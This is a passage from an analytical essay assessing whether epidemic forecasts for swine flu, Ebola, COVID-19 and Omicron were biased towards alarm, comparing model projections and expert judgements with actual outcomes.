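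Two uncertain numbers are enough to produce such a range. In a country of 62 million, 3,100 people die if 5% fall ill and 0.1% of those die, while 65,000 die if 30% fall ill and 0.35% of those die. Early in an outbreak doctors mostly see the severe cases, so a new virus tends to look deadlier than it is. Ministers responded mainly by buying vaccines and antiviral drugs and didn't close the economy, so the error did much less harm than a similar one would have done in 2020.

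In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by 20 January 2015. The projection assumed 2.5 actual cases for every reported one, no further intervention, and no change in people's behaviour. The two countries had reported about 19,000 cases by that date, or 47,000 after the same adjustment for unreported cases, so the projection was about 30 times that adjusted figure.

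The condition clearly did not hold, because foreign governments sent troops and built treatment centres, and many communities changed how they buried their dead. Without re-running the model under the actual response, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the scenario and how much from the model. The same projection indicated that the epidemic would end if about 70% of patients received care in settings where they were unlikely to infect others. That threshold was more useful to the people planning the response than the headline number. Still, other published forecasts of Ebola deaths were also too high, which supports the claim about alarm.

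### Whether famous misses are a fair sample

Ioannidis and colleagues dismiss a dataset of 72 historical epidemics because historians remember the deadliest outbreaks. The same objection applies to their own examples, since journalists and critics remember the forecasts that went badly wrong. They also say that extreme forecasts are more likely to reach the public.

A fairer sample includes every forecast that met some rule fixed in advance. In the Forecast Hub's main evaluation, 18 of 28 models predicted deaths better than a no-change baseline. Case forecasts look worse. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two thirds of the models did worse than assuming that cases would stay level, and a third did worse than extending a straight line. These results support a modest version of the first premise, that many models were poor and that an official who chose one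 at random would often have done better by extending a straight line. But they cover forecasts only a few weeks ahead, so they are little help in estimating how often long-range projections miss by a factor of ten.

Many lists of failures also compare the outcome with the upper end of the forecast range, which makes even good forecasters look alarmist. If a 95% interval is well calibrated and the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below it, the outcome will be below the upper end 39 times out of 40.

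Worst-case figures are also mistaken for predictions. The popular list of Ferguson's failures compares up to 150 million deaths from bird flu with 282 actual deaths, but the larger number was for a pandemic that would occur only if the virus began spreading easily between people. The Ferret, a Scottish news site that checked a version of the list, noted that Report 9's figure for an uncontrolled epidemic was not a prediction either. Modellers share some of the blame. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends such calculations as worst cases, but acknowledges that modellers could say explicitly that the worst case will not happen in practice.

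Ioannidis and colleagues used the wrong date in their Georgia comparison, but other 2020 forecasts they cite were badly wrong. A US government projection that The New York Times reported in early May put the country at about 3,000 deaths a day by 1 June and 200,000 new cases a day by the end of May. Ioannidis and colleagues give the recorded figures as 731 and 20,724. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, from the University of Pennsylvania, projected 350,000 US deaths by the end of June if states reopened. By then, about 123,000 people had died.

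One forecast that Ioannidis and colleagues listed as a failure later came true. On 10 June, Ashish Jha, a public health researcher at Harvard, warned that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September if 800 to 1,000 people kept dying each day. Ioannidis and colleagues counted this as a failure because daily deaths soon dropped below that level, and said they would add the September total when it was available. Daily deaths rose again over the summer, and the country passed 200,000 deaths on 22 September.

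### Low forecasts in 2020

Some of the worst forecasts of 2020 were too low, and Ioannidis made one of them. On 9 April, he published an estimate that COVID-19 would cause fewer than 40,000 deaths in the United States that season. Science-Based Medicine, a site run by doctors and scientists who criticise what they consider bad medicine, notes that 21,993 Americans had died by then, 1,921 of them that day. At that rate, the country would pass 40,000 deaths in less than ten days. By the end of May, the toll was 107,000.

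The version of 11 June didn't mention this forecast, and *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* pointed out the omission six days later. In the later June draft, Ioannidis calls himself a fool for having given the number. He blames reporting delays at weekends, a broad definition of a COVID-19 death and, above all, the failure to protect nursing homes, which he had not imagined. Modellers use a version of that last defence when they say that a forecast assumed conditions that did not hold. It may well be true, but he didn't state any such condition when he gave the original estimate.

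His earlier figure of 10,000 US deaths is harder to judge. In a March 2020 article, he assumed that 1% of Americans would be infected and that 0.3% of those would die. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* presents the result as one end of a very wide range, as does Ioannidis himself. Science-Based Medicine's *10,000 deaths* replies that he described the pessimistic end, more than 40 million deaths, as a scenario "which I do not espouse". That figure is also worldwide, while the 10,000 is for the US alone. If 60% of Americans were infected and 1% of those died, as the pessimistic scenario assumed, the US toll would be about two million. A range of 10,000 to two million US deaths was defensible in mid-March, but the article's tone pointed readers towards the lower end.

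At about the same time, a group at the University of Oxford that included Sunetra Gupta fitted an SIR model to the first deaths in the UK and Italy. One of its scenarios had 68% of the UK population infected by 19 March, which would have meant the epidemic was nearly over. Early deaths alone could not rule this out, because a widespread mild virus and a rare deadly one can produce the same number of deaths. The researchers called for antibody surveys to check how many people had been infected, and surveys that summer found antibodies in only about 5% of people.

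Other forecasts were also too low. IHME's April estimate of deaths in the first American wave was well below the actual toll, and Report 9's figures for deaths under suppression also fell well short. England's epidemic exceeded the country's own reasonable worst case that autumn. The Forecast Hub's death forecasts were too low in rising waves and too high in falling ones, which suggests that forecasters were slow to expect a change of direction rather than biased towards alarm. The claim of bias is better supported for projections that assume no controls and no increase in public caution.

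### Omicron in December 2021

Britain's projections for the Omicron variant are better evidence for the critics, because by then modellers had almost two years of data. In December 2021 SPI-M-O published scenarios for England that assumed no restrictions beyond those already in place, which included masks in many indoor spaces and advice to work from home. Projected deaths peaked at between 600 and 6,000 a day. The government added no legal restrictions, so that assumption held, but actual deaths averaged fewer than 300 a day at their peak.

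Modellers had little evidence on how severe Omicron was, and in several scenarios they assumed it was as severe as the earlier Delta variant. It turned out to be considerably milder in a population with so much immunity. Some people also cut their contacts before Christmas without being ordered to. Ministers waited for better evidence on severity instead of acting on the highest projections, and this time waiting was the right choice. They couldn't have known that when the scenarios appeared, and the same delay would have done great harm if Omicron had been as severe as Delta.

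The British scenarios overstated deaths, mainly because they assumed the variant was more severe than it was. American forecasts for the same variant tended to understate how fast cases would rise, Lopez and colleagues found. Discounting every projection as alarmist would have helped a government correct for the British error but would have made the American one worse.

### Human forecasters

A minister who gives models little weight usually has to rely on expert judgement instead. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter of the University of Cambridge asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 that year. The typical expert said about 30,000 and the typical member of the public about 25,000. The actual toll was roughly 75,000. For this and other questions, people also gave ranges that they were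 75% sure contained the answer. The experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the public's 12%.

The experts were better calibrated than the public but still badly overconfident, and both groups tended to underestimate the pandemic. Some individual experts were further off. According to Science-Based Medicine, Paul Offit, a leading vaccine specialist, said on 2 March 2020 that he couldn't imagine the virus doing even a tenth of the damage that influenza does in the United States each year. The health policy expert Ezekiel Emanuel erred the other way, predicting in late March that the country would have 100 million cases within four weeks. Ioannidis and colleagues list his prediction as a failed forecast, but it shows that unaided judgement can exaggerate too.

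Regular practice and combining many people's forecasts seem to help. For *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected weekly forecasts from volunteers between May and August 2021. The combined human forecast predicted cases and deaths about as well as the European Forecast Hub's ensemble of models, although the result depended on the details of scoring. The volunteers could see recent data and look up the models' predictions, so the study partly tested how well people forecast with the help of models.

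Some early human forecasts did better by allowing for more uncertainty. A forecaster interviewed by UnHerd in spring 2020 thought a sensible early range for US deaths would have run from very few to millions. The forecasting group had scored only three questions at the time, and the forecaster called the results mostly statistical noise.

### Which premises survive

The claim that projections have repeatedly missed by large factors holds for long-range projections made early in an outbreak, but not for well-tested forecasts of deaths a few weeks ahead. Swine flu is the clearest example of these misses, while BSE is a poor one. At least one cause of error, sensitivity to mistakes in early data, can't be fixed. Most of the other causes on the list are practices that modellers can improve.

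Pandemic forecasts do not generally lean towards alarm. Projections that assume no control measures have often been far too high, but forecasts of growing waves have often been too low, and experts asked for their own estimates in April 2020 were lower still. Even a consistent lean towards alarm would be a reason to correct projections rather than ignore them. If a group's figures were always about five times too high, a minister could divide them by five and plan quite well. But in March 2020 nobody knew whether the next error would be an overestimate, as with swine flu, or an underestimate, like the forecast of 40,000 American deaths.

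Without that bias, the argument supports a narrower conclusion. Early long-range projections deserve little weight as predictions of how many people will die, and governments should replace them quickly as surveys and hospital data come in, as Ioannidis and colleagues also recommend. But a minister who sets a projection aside and keeps schools open is still relying on a forecast that the epidemic will be mild enough to allow it, and that forecast should have to pass the same tests.
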